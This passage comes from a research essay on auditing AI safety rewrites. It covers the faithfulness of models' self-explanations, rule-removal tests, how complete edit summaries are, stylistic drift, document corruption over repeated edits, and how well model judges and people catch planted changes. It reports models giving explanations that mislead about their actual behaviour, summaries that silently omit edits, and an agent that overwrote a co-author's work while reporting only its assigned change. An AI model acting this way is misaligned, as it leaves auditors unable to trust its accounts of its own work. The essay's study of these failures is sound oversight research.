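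Two of the metrics scored close to zero, but those scores overstate how badly they did. Their output is yes or no, so both explanations can easily get the same score, and the researchers counted ties as failures. The analogy results also deserve little weight, because a check suggested that the changes to the models' knowledge often hadn't worked for that task. The seven metrics didn't include the concept-level method of Matton and colleagues.

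The choice of metric also matters in newer work. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two other metrics to explanations by four models on six sets of questions. The metrics conflicted on about half of the explanations. Some of the conflict may come from the researchers' cut-off, which counted only the top-scoring quarter on one metric as faithful. Even so, if a developer reports that its rewriter's rationales are "80% faithful", an auditor should ask which metric it used and how anyone checked that metric.

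### Using explanations to predict behaviour

Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any explanation would be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes. They suggested asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) take that approach in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave in similar cases.

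They gave a model a short description, such as a patient's age, symptoms and test results, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment and an explanation. They then took a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two features. A second model predicted the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it. If *A*₀ is the share of correct predictions without explanations and *A*₁ the share with them, the score is

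(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%, so the number of errors falls by 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11% to 37%. This is the best evidence that self-explanations are worth reading, and it comes from much more capable models than those in the earlier tests.

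A model's explanation of its own answer was only slightly more useful for prediction than another model's explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by less for the other families. The researchers see this as evidence that models have some private knowledge of their own decisions, but the replacement explanations still provided most of the benefit. If the same is true of safety rewrites, a separate model's description of the edits could be nearly as useful for prediction as the rewriter's own rationale.

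Some explanations made prediction worse. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. An auditor who relied on the stated principle would have expected it to drive on again.

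Results also depended heavily on the subject. Explanations removed about 43% of prediction errors in a diabetes dataset but only 6% in the moral dilemmas. Safety decisions may well be more like the dilemmas.

It is unclear whether better models will give more faithful explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a model edits an input so that its own answer should change, and researchers check whether it does. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size in one family of open models, but found no clear trend among the leading commercial models.

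For the paracetamol rewrite, a comparable test would show an observer the model's rationale ("I removed a specific dose and added advice to see a pharmacist") and ask the observer to predict how the model will rewrite a page about an antihistamine. The prediction would be harder to score than a yes-or-no answer, because a rewrite can match it in some edits and not in others. Mayne and colleagues describe extending such tests to free text as an open problem.

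### Removing the rule

Cutting the rewrite into edits makes the scoring problem easier, because each edit either appears or doesn't. If the model attributes an edit to a safety rule, an auditor can remove the rule, run the rewriter again, and see whether the edit still appears. One run isn't enough, since models vary their wording from one run to the next. The auditor should run the rewriter many times and calculate

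effect = *P*(edit | rule) − *P*(edit | no rule),

where each *P* is the share of runs in which the edit appears. An effect near 1 means that the edit depends almost entirely on the rule, and an effect near 0 means that removing the rule makes little difference. A negative effect means that the rule makes the edit less common.

No known study has applied this test to safety rewrites, but its parts appear in earlier work. Jacovi and Goldberg describe erasure tests, in which researchers delete the parts of an input that an explanation marks as important and expect the decision to change. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which the model itself lists the important words.

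A closer precedent shows why the test needs a control. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between candidates, such as films, and to say what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. As a control, Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The difference was significant in only one of three experiments, where the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence. The strongest result was that even an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had named than to another profile.

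So a change to the input can alter a model's output whatever the change contains. An auditor who removes a safety rule should also try removing an unrelated rule of about the same length. The full test has five steps:

1. Ask the model which rule led to the edit.
2. Define the edit by its result, so that a program can recognise it in differently worded rewrites. For E1, the result could be that the rewrite gives no maximum daily dose of paracetamol.
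3. Run the rewriter many times on the original text with all its rules.
4. Run it the same number of times without the cited rule, and again without an unrelated rule, keeping everything else the same.
5. Compare how often the edit appears.

Suppose the model's stated rationale for removing the dose (E1) is a rule against stating drug doses, and its stated rationale for deleting the ibuprofen sentence (E3) is a rule against recommending drug combinations. The rules and the numbers below are invented. Each cell shows how many of 100 runs contain the edit.

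| Condition | E1: no maximum dose | E3: no permission to take ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|
| All rules in place | 94 | 61 |
| Cited rule removed | 22 | 57 |
| Unrelated rule removed | 92 | 60 |
| Effect of the cited rule | 0.72 | 0.04 |

The model's explanation of E1 passes the test, because the model usually keeps the dose when the rule is removed, and removing an unrelated rule makes almost no difference. But the explanation is incomplete, since the model still deletes the dose in 22 runs without the rule. If the rule never prevents the edit, about 72 of the 94 deletions (77%) depend on it, and the rest would have happened anyway. The auditor can't tell which group a particular rewrite belongs to.

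The explanation of E3 looks doubtful, since the ibuprofen sentence disappears about as often without the rule as with it. A next step would be to remove any instruction to be brief and see whether the sentence stays.

The sample size limits what the auditor can conclude. If *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the two shares and each comes from *n* runs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) / *n*].

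The margin for E1 is about 0.09, which is small compared with the effect of 0.72. The margin for E3 is about 0.14, so the true effect could be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.18. Reducing that margin to 0.05 would take about 740 runs in each condition, which is practical for a few disputed edits in a short text but not for every edit in a large collection.

Overlapping rules can also hide a rule's effect. If the auditor deletes the rule against doses, the model might still remove the dose because a second rule discourages medical advice without a referral. The measured effect of the deleted rule would then be close to zero, although both rules support the edit. This could easily happen, since many of the 16 principles used in Constitutional AI are similar. The auditor can look for overlap by removing related rules together, or by starting with no safety rules and adding the cited one.

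Some rewriters have no written rule to remove. Aligner's corrector, for example, learned from pairs of original and corrected answers. To test an explanation such as "I avoid giving doses", a developer would have to train a second corrector without the pairs that remove doses, which takes far more work than editing a prompt. Even a rewriter with written rules may have learned the same caution in training, so if removing a rule has little effect, the model may still have had a safety reason for the edit.

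Parcalabescu and Frank's objection applies here too, because the test compares outputs and doesn't look inside the model. It matters less here because "I removed the dose because of the rule" is a claim about an input, and removing that input tests the claim directly. The test doesn't show how the rule had its effect, and it can't confirm a claim such as "I was worried about overdoses".

Developers who already choose their rules at random could get similar evidence without running the model again. In Constitutional AI, a randomly chosen principle guided each revision, so a developer with the records could compare how often a certain kind of edit, such as an added warning, appears under each principle. The comparison should use only the first revision of each answer, because later revisions start from texts that earlier principles have changed. It would give the average effect of a principle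 across many texts, which is more useful for deciding whether to keep the principle than for explaining one rewrite.

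## Which changes labels and summaries leave out

Both statements in the model's rationale for the paracetamol rewrite are accurate, but the rationale omits the strengthened claim about drinking (E2) and the deleted permission to take ibuprofen (E3). The fifth premise in the argument for using labelled traces is that they close such gaps. But even when a trace lists every edit, a harmless label can obscure what an edit changed, and some changes are visible only in the rewrite as a whole.

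### Measuring completeness

Suppose a rewrite contains *n* changes. Let *d*ᵢ be 1 if an explanation describes change *i*, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

completeness = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*.

The rationale covers two of the four changes, so its completeness is 50%. The formula counts all changes equally, so a poor explanation can score well. If the model had also corrected 16 commas and mentioned that it had fixed the punctuation, completeness would rise to 18/20, or 90%, even though the rationale would still leave out E2 and E3.

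An auditor can correct for this by giving each change a weight *w*ᵢ for its severity:

weighted completeness = (*w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ).

Comma changes with a weight of 0 don't count. The other weights are a matter of judgment, and two sensible auditors could choose differently. In this invented example, the first auditor thinks removing the maximum dose is the most serious change, while the second thinks readers will find the dose on the packet.

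| Edit | In the rationale? | First auditor's weight | Second auditor's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, dose removed | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| E2, claim strengthened | No | 1 | 2 |
| E3, permission deleted | No | 2 | 2 |
| E4, referral added | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted completeness | | 4/7 (57%) | 2/6 (33%) |

Auditors should therefore set the weights before they read the explanation, because afterwards they may be tempted to decide that the changes it covers are the important ones. For the same reason, the rewriting model shouldn't set the weights.

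The score also depends on what counts as one change. Dividing the paracetamol rewrite in different ways gave the rationale scores from 33% to 67%. Longer documents are harder to divide because they repeat information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of omissions in AI-written clinical notes, describes a fact that appears in three sections of a note. A clinician would consider removing it from all three a single edit, but a diff would show three. The study counts it as one, and has a separate category for notes that lose the main statement of a fact but keep the other mentions.

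A rationale can mislead when the model removes information from only one of the places it appears. For example, if a web page gives the paracetamol dose in its introduction, main text and a table, and the model deletes it only from the main text, "I removed a specific dose" describes the edit correctly but wrongly suggests that the page no longer gives the dose.

Vague descriptions are also a problem. "I improved the wording throughout" arguably covers E2, but it would cover any other edit too. A reasonable rule is to count a description only if a reader could use it to find the edit.

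### Unlisted and mislabelled changes

A trace of the paracetamol rewrite that lists all four edits has a completeness of 100%, even if it mislabels E2 as "clarity". It therefore helps to report one figure for the changes an account lists and another for those it describes correctly.

| Account of the rewrite | Changes listed | Changes described correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The model's rationale | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
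| Trace with E2 labelled "clarity" | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Trace with E2 labelled "claim strengthened" | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

An auditor can find unlisted changes by applying the listed edits to the original text and comparing the result with the rewrite. This comparison doesn't catch mislabelled changes, so a person or a second classifier has to check the labels.

A wrong label does more harm when the auditor uses labels to decide which edits to read. An auditor who reads every entry will see "may lower" next to "lowers" and can ignore the label, but one who skips edits labelled "clarity" will miss E2. The classifier that Ruan and colleagues tested overused "clarity", so an auditor who skips those edits could miss some changes of fact or claim even if the trace lists them all.

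A model can also make unlisted changes far from the edit it was asked to make. *RevGuard* (2026) describes an AI agent asked only to change the title of a paper in a shared document. Meanwhile, a co-author rewrites another part of the paper. When the agent saves its work, it overwrites the file with the copy it read at the start and erases the co-author's changes. "I changed the title" would be a true account of the task, but it would give readers no reason to check the other sections.

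### How much summaries leave out

Ruan and colleagues measured completeness most directly. They compared how the study's annotators and GPT-4 summarized the edits to 42 scientific papers, which averaged 33 sentence edits each. GPT-4 received the full list of a paper's edits, each with its action, intent label and section title. The researchers then linked every summary sentence to the edits it described.

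| Measure | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Edits covered | 98.82% | 79.09% |
| Sentences that accurately describe real edits | 100% | 95.96% |
| Sentences specific enough to link to particular edits | 95.56% | 89.82% |
| Edits per summary sentence | 1.74 | 2.36 |
| Average length in words | 346 | 309 |

GPT-4 was much better at avoiding false statements than at including every edit. On average it left out about seven edits per paper, while people left out fewer than one. An auditor who checked each of GPT-4's sentences against the paper would find few errors and could easily conclude the summary was sound.

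These omissions are more worrying because GPT-4 had a complete labelled list of the edits and still left out a fifth of them. A model that writes a rationale without such a list has to identify its changes as well as report them. However, the coverage figure gives every edit equal weight. If GPT-4 mostly skipped grammar corrections, its weighted completeness would be higher.

This result is from 2024 and used a model that is now several generations old. No known study has repeated the count with a current model, so the 21% omission rate may not apply to today's models.

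The human figure of 99% comes from annotators whose job was to describe the changes. People who describe their own edits in passing do much worse. In *Edisum*, Šakota, Johnson and colleagues (2024) examined 100 randomly chosen Wikipedia edits and the editors' short summaries of them. Two of the researchers judged each summary. Both called it misleading in 23% of cases, and at least one did in 46%. The usual faults were vagueness and covering only part of the edit. Experienced editors did better than anonymous ones, but 12% of their summaries were still misleading according to both judges.

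Šakota and colleagues also trained a small model to write summaries from the differences between two versions of a text. They showed three raters four summaries of each edit (the editor's, GPT-4's and two from variants of the small model) and asked them to pick the best and the worst. The raters picked GPT-4's summary as the best most often, and the better small model roughly matched the editors.

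A closer look at 150 of these summaries suggests that raters don't reliably mark summaries down for omissions. About 25% of the editors' winning summaries were incomplete. Only 4% of GPT-4's winning summaries were incomplete, compared with 32% of those that came neither first nor last. These percentages come from small groups, but a developer who chooses a rewriter's explanations by asking people which they prefer may be favoring explanations that leave things out.

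More recent work has mostly studied software, where AI agents now write both the code and its description. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) measured how similar in meaning these descriptions were to the code changes. On one measure the average was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people, and on another it was 0.83 and 0.78. The descriptions are evidently about the right changes. But a similarity score for a whole description is a poor test of completeness, because leaving out one altered line among hundreds would barely lower it. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) notes that there had been very little research on mismatches between agents' descriptions and their code.

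### Small edits that add up

So far, each change left out of the labels or summaries has been one that somebody could identify. A rewrite might also change a text through many edits that are each too slight to deserve a warning.

The best evidence on this comes from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. Its researchers used 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, arguing for or against self-driving cars. An expert had given feedback on each essay, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same first drafts and feedback to three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) with five different instructions:

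- improve the essay generally;
- make only necessary corrections;
- fix grammar without changing the content;
- finish the essay;
- expand on its ideas.

The students' own revisions show what a person would have done with the same draft. To compare revisions, the researchers used a program that turns each essay into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for essays that have similar meanings. They reduced the lists to points on a flat map and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision.

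The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' were longer and pointed the same way, towards a part of the map with no human essays. The shift was largest when the models finished or expanded an essay, and still considerable when they were supposed to correct only the grammar. Of the three models, GPT-5-mini moved the essays furthest and Claude Haiku the least.

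The numbers behind such a map reflect style as well as content, so a shift on it doesn't prove that an essay's argument changed. Some of the shift is probably style. When told to make only necessary corrections, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

Changes of style can affect meaning when there are enough of them. If a model turns "I worry that the sensors fail in snow" into "Sensors may fail in snow", an annotator could reasonably label the edit "style". Thirty such edits would turn an essay about one person's fears into an impersonal assessment of a technology. The labels in the trace would not show this change, because each one describes a single edit.

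In a more dramatic printed example, a student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, with the grammar-only instruction, reversed the comparison by writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, which the reversed comparison no longer supports, and strengthened that claim by dropping "perhaps", as in E2.

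A trace could miss the reversal in this example. A word-level diff records two replacements, "perks" with "drawbacks" and "persistent cons" with "benefits", separated by four unchanged words. The proximity rule that Tian and colleagues tested merges only adjacent changes, so it would keep these two separate, and a classifier would have to label each half of the reversal without the other. If the trace took its labels from the developer's instruction, both replacements would be labelled "grammar". The researchers chose the example, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It also doesn't show small edits accumulating, since one correct label, such as "claim", would have exposed the reversal.

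The shared direction of the models' arrows matters most to a developer who rewrites a large collection. Suppose every revision moves a text by the same distance *s* on the map. If the directions are random, the moves largely cancel, and the average position of *n* texts shifts by only about *s*/√*n*, or roughly a ninth of *s* for 86 essays. If all the moves are in the same direction, the average shifts by the full *s*, however many texts there are. A million lightly rewritten web pages could therefore differ noticeably from the originals as a body of training data, even though an auditor might approve any one of them.

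Lan and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that sentence-level analysis can obscure broader patterns in documents with many edits, and they recommend paragraph and document labels for changes such as reorganisation. A document label would still not reveal a drift too small to notice in any one document.

### Damage over repeated edits

Changes can also build up over time, as when a model revises the same text again and again. In Constitutional AI, for instance, the model revised each answer four times. Suppose that a model revises the sentence about drinking in three rounds:

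| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | Regular heavy drinking may lower the safe dose. |
| Round 1 | Regular heavy drinking can lower the safe dose. |
| Round 2 | Regular heavy drinking lowers the safe dose. |
| Round 3 | Heavy drinking lowers the safe dose. |

A lenient annotator could label each step "clarity", but between the first version and the last, a possibility became a certainty, and a claim about habitual heavy drinking expanded to include a single night of it. An auditor should compare the final text with the original, as well as each version with the one before it.

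Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much models damage documents over many rounds of editing. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of work, from accounting to music notation, and uses reversible edits. In one task, the model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a fresh session, it merges the files back into one list in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original document, so any difference is damage, and nobody has to write a reference answer.

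Ordinary similarity measures would be too crude for this comparison, so the researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each kind of document. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't lower it at all. This is a form of severity weighting, with the weights fixed in advance.

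The main test chained ten such round trips, or 20 edits. These are the scores, out of 100, for the three strongest of the 19 models and for the older GPT-4o:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three strongest models had lost about a quarter of the content by the end, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Losses were greater in longer documents. With GPT 5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) scored 91.4 after 20 edits, and those of about 10,000 tokens scored 59.9.

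In individual runs, models often got through a round with almost no damage and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single round. These large failures accounted for about 80% of the total loss, although the averages look like a steady build-up of small errors. This pattern suits labelled traces, because one large error is easier to list and label than many small ones. It also weakens the case that gradual change is the main danger, at least for factual content. The scoring programs ignore wording that doesn't affect the facts, so they wouldn't detect the drift in style and emphasis that the essay study found.

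Weaker models did most of their damage by deleting content, while the strongest mostly kept the content but made it inaccurate. An auditor can find deletions by the action recorded in the trace, but a changed figure looks like any other modification, so the auditor depends more on the label to find it.

Newer models have superseded all of those in the table, and no later scores on the benchmark are known. The newer models may well do much better, since the score for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT 5.4. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking the model's work. *RevGuard*, from November 2026, still cites the finding as a reason to control what agents may edit.

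The round-trip method would not work directly on safety rewrites, because they are meant to be irreversible. If a model could restore a deleted hazard from the rewritten text, the rewrite would have failed. The scoring programs are easier to adapt. A developer could write one that extracts the doses, warnings and permissions from medical pages, and compare its output before and after a rewrite.

### Describing the rewrite as a whole

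If some changes belong to no single edit, labels for the whole document could record them. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) similarly recommends training coding agents to reason about a full set of changes when they describe it, not just combine the notes they wrote at each step.

For the student essays, useful document labels might be "stance: against, now neutral" or "first person removed". "Tone changed" would be much less useful because it would apply to nearly every rewrite by a model. Simple counts may work better than labels in some cases. A program can count how often words like "may" and "perhaps" occur in each version, or how many sentences contain a warning, without having to judge why the text was changed. The counts don't show whether a change was acceptable, and they can miss changes that cancel out, such as deleting one warning and adding another.

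Counts are also better for detecting drift across large collections. A developer could compare a million original pages with their rewrites and find that "may" had become 30% less common, which an auditor reading individual traces would probably never notice.

The other remedy is a list of the claims in the text before and after. Martin and Van Durme (2026), in *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring*, built a system that keeps such a list next to the diff, although its purpose is to add information to documents and not to make them safer. They tested it by updating English Wikipedia articles with facts from other language editions:

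1. A model breaks the English article and the foreign ones into short factual claims.
2. It marks each foreign claim as already covered, in conflict with the English article, or absent from it.
3. It drops the covered claims, sets the conflicting ones aside for a person to review, and assigns each absent claim to a section.
4. It rewrites only the sections that are due to receive a claim.
5. A program compares the old and new articles and produces a diff.

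The reviewer gets a list of the claims to be added to the article, along with the changes to its wording. This made the updates more thorough, as the finished articles included 89% of the intended claims, compared with 72% when the model worked directly from the foreign text.

The list did much less to preserve the original content. The articles kept 95.0% of their original claims with the list and 94.6% without it. In a separate test, seven models answered questions about the original content, and their average accuracy fell from 92.0% with the old articles to 87.7% with the new ones. Some of that drop may be because the new articles are longer, which makes answers harder to find.

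Martin and Van Durme's list records what the model plans to add. If the model drops an old claim while rewriting a section, the list won't show it, and the reviewer has to spot the loss in the diff. For a safety rewrite, a plan to "remove the dose and add a referral" would leave out E2 and E3, as the rationale does. Comparing the claims in the finished rewrite with those in the original would catch both, as well as the claim that grew stronger over three rounds. It would do little to catch changes in emphasis, since a rewrite can keep every claim and still move the most important warning to the last paragraph.

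A developer can also limit what the model may change, so that there is less to describe. In *RevGuard*, a model turns the user's request into a contract listing which parts of a document the agent may edit. A second model reviews the contract, a fixed program produces its final version, and the agent can't quietly extend it while working. A contract that covered only the sentence about the dose would have blocked E2 and E3. This approach suits light corrections, where someone already knows which passage is hazardous. It wouldn't help when the model has to turn a web page into a conversation between parent and child, because the contract would have to cover the whole text.

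## Whether labels help an auditor more than a diff or a rationale

The sixth premise in the argument for labelled traces is that the labels help auditors. No known study has tested this directly by giving some auditors a labelled trace of a safety rewrite and others a diff or a rationale. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted errors in a text or a program and counted how many a model or a person caught. These experiments suggest that telling a checker what kinds of change to look for helps. Pointing the checker to particular places is riskier, because the checker may then pay less attention to the rest.

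### What counts as help

Evidence is useful to an auditor if it improves at least one of these outcomes without making the others much worse:

- how many harmful changes the auditor catches;
- how many harmless changes the auditor wrongly rejects (false alarms);
- how long the audit takes;
- how well the auditor's confidence matches the results.

An auditor can easily do well on one of these measures alone. Rejecting every edit catches every harmful change, while approving every edit is quick and raises no false alarms. Confidence matters because an auditor who is wrongly sure of a verdict won't ask for a second opinion. A better harm score can't replace these measures because it doesn't show that a hazard was removed. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei et al., 2026) found that a rewrite can change the score without changing the text's meaning.

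The standard also depends on whether the auditor uses a trace to sort edits, which means deciding what to read first, or to certify a rewrite, which means declaring all of it acceptable. When the auditor is sorting, a wrong label only delays the reading of an edit, but an auditor who certifies a rewrite also approves any change they missed. Kaliutau points out that the next reader or program may see the approval and never see the original wording.

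### Planted changes and model judges

Kaliutau's November 2026 study is the closest test of whether an automated auditor notices a small change inside a larger rewrite. Kaliutau took 80 passages of 47 to 262 words and altered one qualifier in each. Forty alterations changed possibility or necessity, such as "may" to "will". Another 29 changed frequency or quantity, such as "some streams" to "all streams", and 11 changed precision, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent".

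Four models then judged whether each altered passage kept the meaning of the original, under three conditions:

- **Bare:** only the qualifier differs from the original.
- **Rewritten:** the model Gemma 4 31B has reworded the rest of the passage, but the sentence with the altered qualifier stays word for word the same as in the bare version.
- **Checklist:** the judge sees the same rewritten passage, with an added instruction to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim, and whether something is possible or necessary.

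Each judge also saw two controls alongside the altered passage. One differed from the original only in its heading, so the judge should approve it, and the other denied what the original said, so the judge should reject it. The judges should have rejected the altered passage every time. These are the cases in which they approved it:

| Judge | Bare | Rewritten | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
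| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 (0%) | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 (0%) |

Kaliutau compared verdicts on the same passages across conditions. Rewording the surroundings raised false approvals by 23 percentage points for GLM, 34 for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 60 for DeepSeek. Adding the checklist then lowered them by 24 points for GLM, 34 for Qwen, 55 for Gemma and 76 for DeepSeek. No judge rejected a rewritten passage if it had approved the bare version, and none approved a passage with the checklist if it had rejected the same passage without it.

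For a safety rewrite, this suggests that E2, the change from "may lower" to "lowers", would be harder to catch if the model had also reworded everything around it. A trace might help by showing the changed words on their own, which is closer to the bare condition. But if the model has reworded every sentence, the trace will have entries for all of them, and an auditor could still miss the one that matters.

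An auditor can also notice a change without objecting to it. In one passage, the alteration changed "often" to "always" in the sentence "We often mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected the bare version but approved the rewritten one, explaining that the "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" did not alter the overall meaning. With the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite and cited the change of frequency.

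Kaliutau searched the judges' explanations for other cases like this. Of the 166 false approvals in the rewritten condition, 26 came with an explanation that contained both the old qualifier and the new one. Gemma accounted for none of these in its 61 false approvals, and Qwen for 13 in its 27. The count is rough, because an explanation can use those words for another purpose, and the judges had to keep their explanations under 35 words. Still, it suggests that judges sometimes overlook a change and sometimes notice it but excuse it. The label "claim strengthened" could help in the first case but might do little in the second.

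### How far the checklist result goes

False approvals fell sharply, but part of the drop may come from a stricter standard. The added instruction listed things to check, but it also told the judges that a change in certainty made a passage unacceptable even if the gist matched. DeepSeek had already flagged the change from "often" to "always" without the checklist, so the stricter standard probably changed its verdict in that case.

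The study also can't show how many false alarms the checklist causes. The only acceptable passage each judge saw was the one with a different heading, which is far easier to approve than a faithful paraphrase. A judge that rejected every reworded passage would have had a perfect score. The checklist may have increased false alarms even on this easy control, since GLM wrongly rejected 4 of 78 without it and 8 of 77 with it.

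Of the 24 rewrites reviewed, 20 contained a possible second change of meaning, so a judge with the checklist may sometimes have rejected a passage for something other than the planted change. One annotator chose the alterations, one model wrote the rewrites, and each judge gave a single answer per passage and condition. Of the 960 planned answers, 36 were missing or unusable, though every effect would have kept its direction whatever the missing answers were. Only three of the eight comparisons met the standards Kaliutau had set in advance for complete data and performance on the controls. The judges were also fairly small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better.

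Other evidence suggests that model judges have trouble with this kind of change. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judge models whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and then edited the claims. When set to comparable levels of stability, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that human annotators said should change it.

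Chen and colleagues distinguished between edits that widen a claim (for example, from one river basin to all basins) and edits that make it more definite (for example, by removing "may"). All seven judges were worse at detecting the second kind, by about 12 percentage points on average. E2 is an edit of the second kind. But each judge rated the two versions separately, so an auditor who can compare them has an easier job.

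### Why a checklist isn't a labelled trace

The checklist greatly reduced false approvals, but that result alone doesn't show that labels work. The checklist resembles a taxonomy in that it names kinds of change, such as frequency, scope and certainty, and several of them match the safety labels that an auditor might want.

But the checklist lists the same things to look for in every passage, and the judge still has to find them. A labelled trace is specific to one rewrite and gives the location and kind of each edit. This can save the auditor the search, but a wrong label can also hide an edit. The checklist doesn't carry that risk because it doesn't describe particular edits.

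Kaliutau's result therefore supports giving auditors a taxonomy. It doesn't test whether somebody should also apply that taxonomy to each edit in advance.

An earlier study of 40 topics came closer to comparing kinds of evidence, because it tested word diffs as well as the checklist. Kaliutau kept the checklist for the larger study because it had reduced false approvals the most, which implies that the diffs helped less. The later paper gives no figures for the diffs, and no separate report of the earlier study is known, so it's unclear how much less they helped or whether they helped at all.

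### People checking a model's edits

The best evidence on human auditors comes from *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023), which presents a text editor called InkSync. GPT-4 suggests edits inside the document, shown in effect as a diff with inserted and deleted words in colour, and the writer accepts or dismisses each one.

Thirty-five people used InkSync to customise emails from a fictional travel agency. On alternate requests, the researchers secretly instructed GPT-4 to introduce subtle factual errors. They then compared how many of the inaccurate edits people kept out of the email or detected:

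| Support | Inaccurate edits prevented or detected |
|---|---|
| Coloured edits only | 23.4% |
| Coloured edits, warnings about new information and suggested web searches | 43.5% |
| All of these, followed by a separate audit of the finished email | 73% |

The warning works like a trace with a single label, "new information". GPT-4 labelled its own edits, and when the researchers labelled 200 of them by hand, their labels matched GPT-4's 97.5% of the time. A rewriting model can evidently apply a simple label accurately, at least when it has no incentive to mislabel its edits.

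The rise from 23.4% to 43.5% is the most encouraging result for labels on individual edits, but the warnings came with suggested searches, so the experiment can't show how much the label contributed. The label also covers only additions, so in the paracetamol rewrite it would probably flag the advice to see a pharmacist (E4) but not the deleted permission to take ibuprofen (E3). About a quarter of the errors got past both the writer and the auditor.

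People also spent an average of 44 seconds on each edit they chose to verify. At that rate, an auditor would need nearly two hours for the 157 edits flagged in the earlier classifier example, and about five and a half hours for all 448. An auditor who only compares two versions would probably be faster than someone searching the web.

Afrin, Kashefi and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Interfaces for Student-Driven Revision Sessions for Argumentative Writing*, tested more detailed labels, although on writers instead of auditors. They showed 86 university students their own earlier revisions of an essay and asked them to revise it again. Each student used one of four interfaces and then rated it from 1 to 5:

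| Interface | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 4.40 | 3.53 |
| Two labels, surface or content | 4.16 | 3.77 |
| Nine labels, applied to whole sentences | 4.09 | 4.33 |
| Nine labels, applied to parts of sentences | 3.75 | 4.11 |

Students liked the detailed labels, but their essays don't show a clear benefit. In the stage when students used the interfaces, improvement didn't differ significantly between the groups. Students with nine labels on whole sentences improved more than the unlabelled group from first draft to last, but they had made some of that progress before they saw the interface. The unlabelled interface also showed plain text with no revisions highlighted, so the study didn't compare a labelled trace with a diff.

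Students who saw two labels rated "I trust the feedback that the system gave me" 3.59 on average, while those who saw nine labels on parts of sentences rated it 4.18. The labels should have been about equally accurate, because people had corrected them by hand in every version. If finer labels look more trustworthy regardless of their accuracy, a detailed trace from a poor classifier could make an auditor overconfident. This is a guess based on one survey question, but an experiment could easily test it.

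In a third interface, from *Read, Revise, Repeat* (Du, Kim and colleagues, 2022), three linguists accepted or rejected edits that came with intent labels. The system's four labels were fluency, coherence, clarity and style. None covered a change of meaning, so an edit that altered a fact would still have carried a label that sounded harmless.

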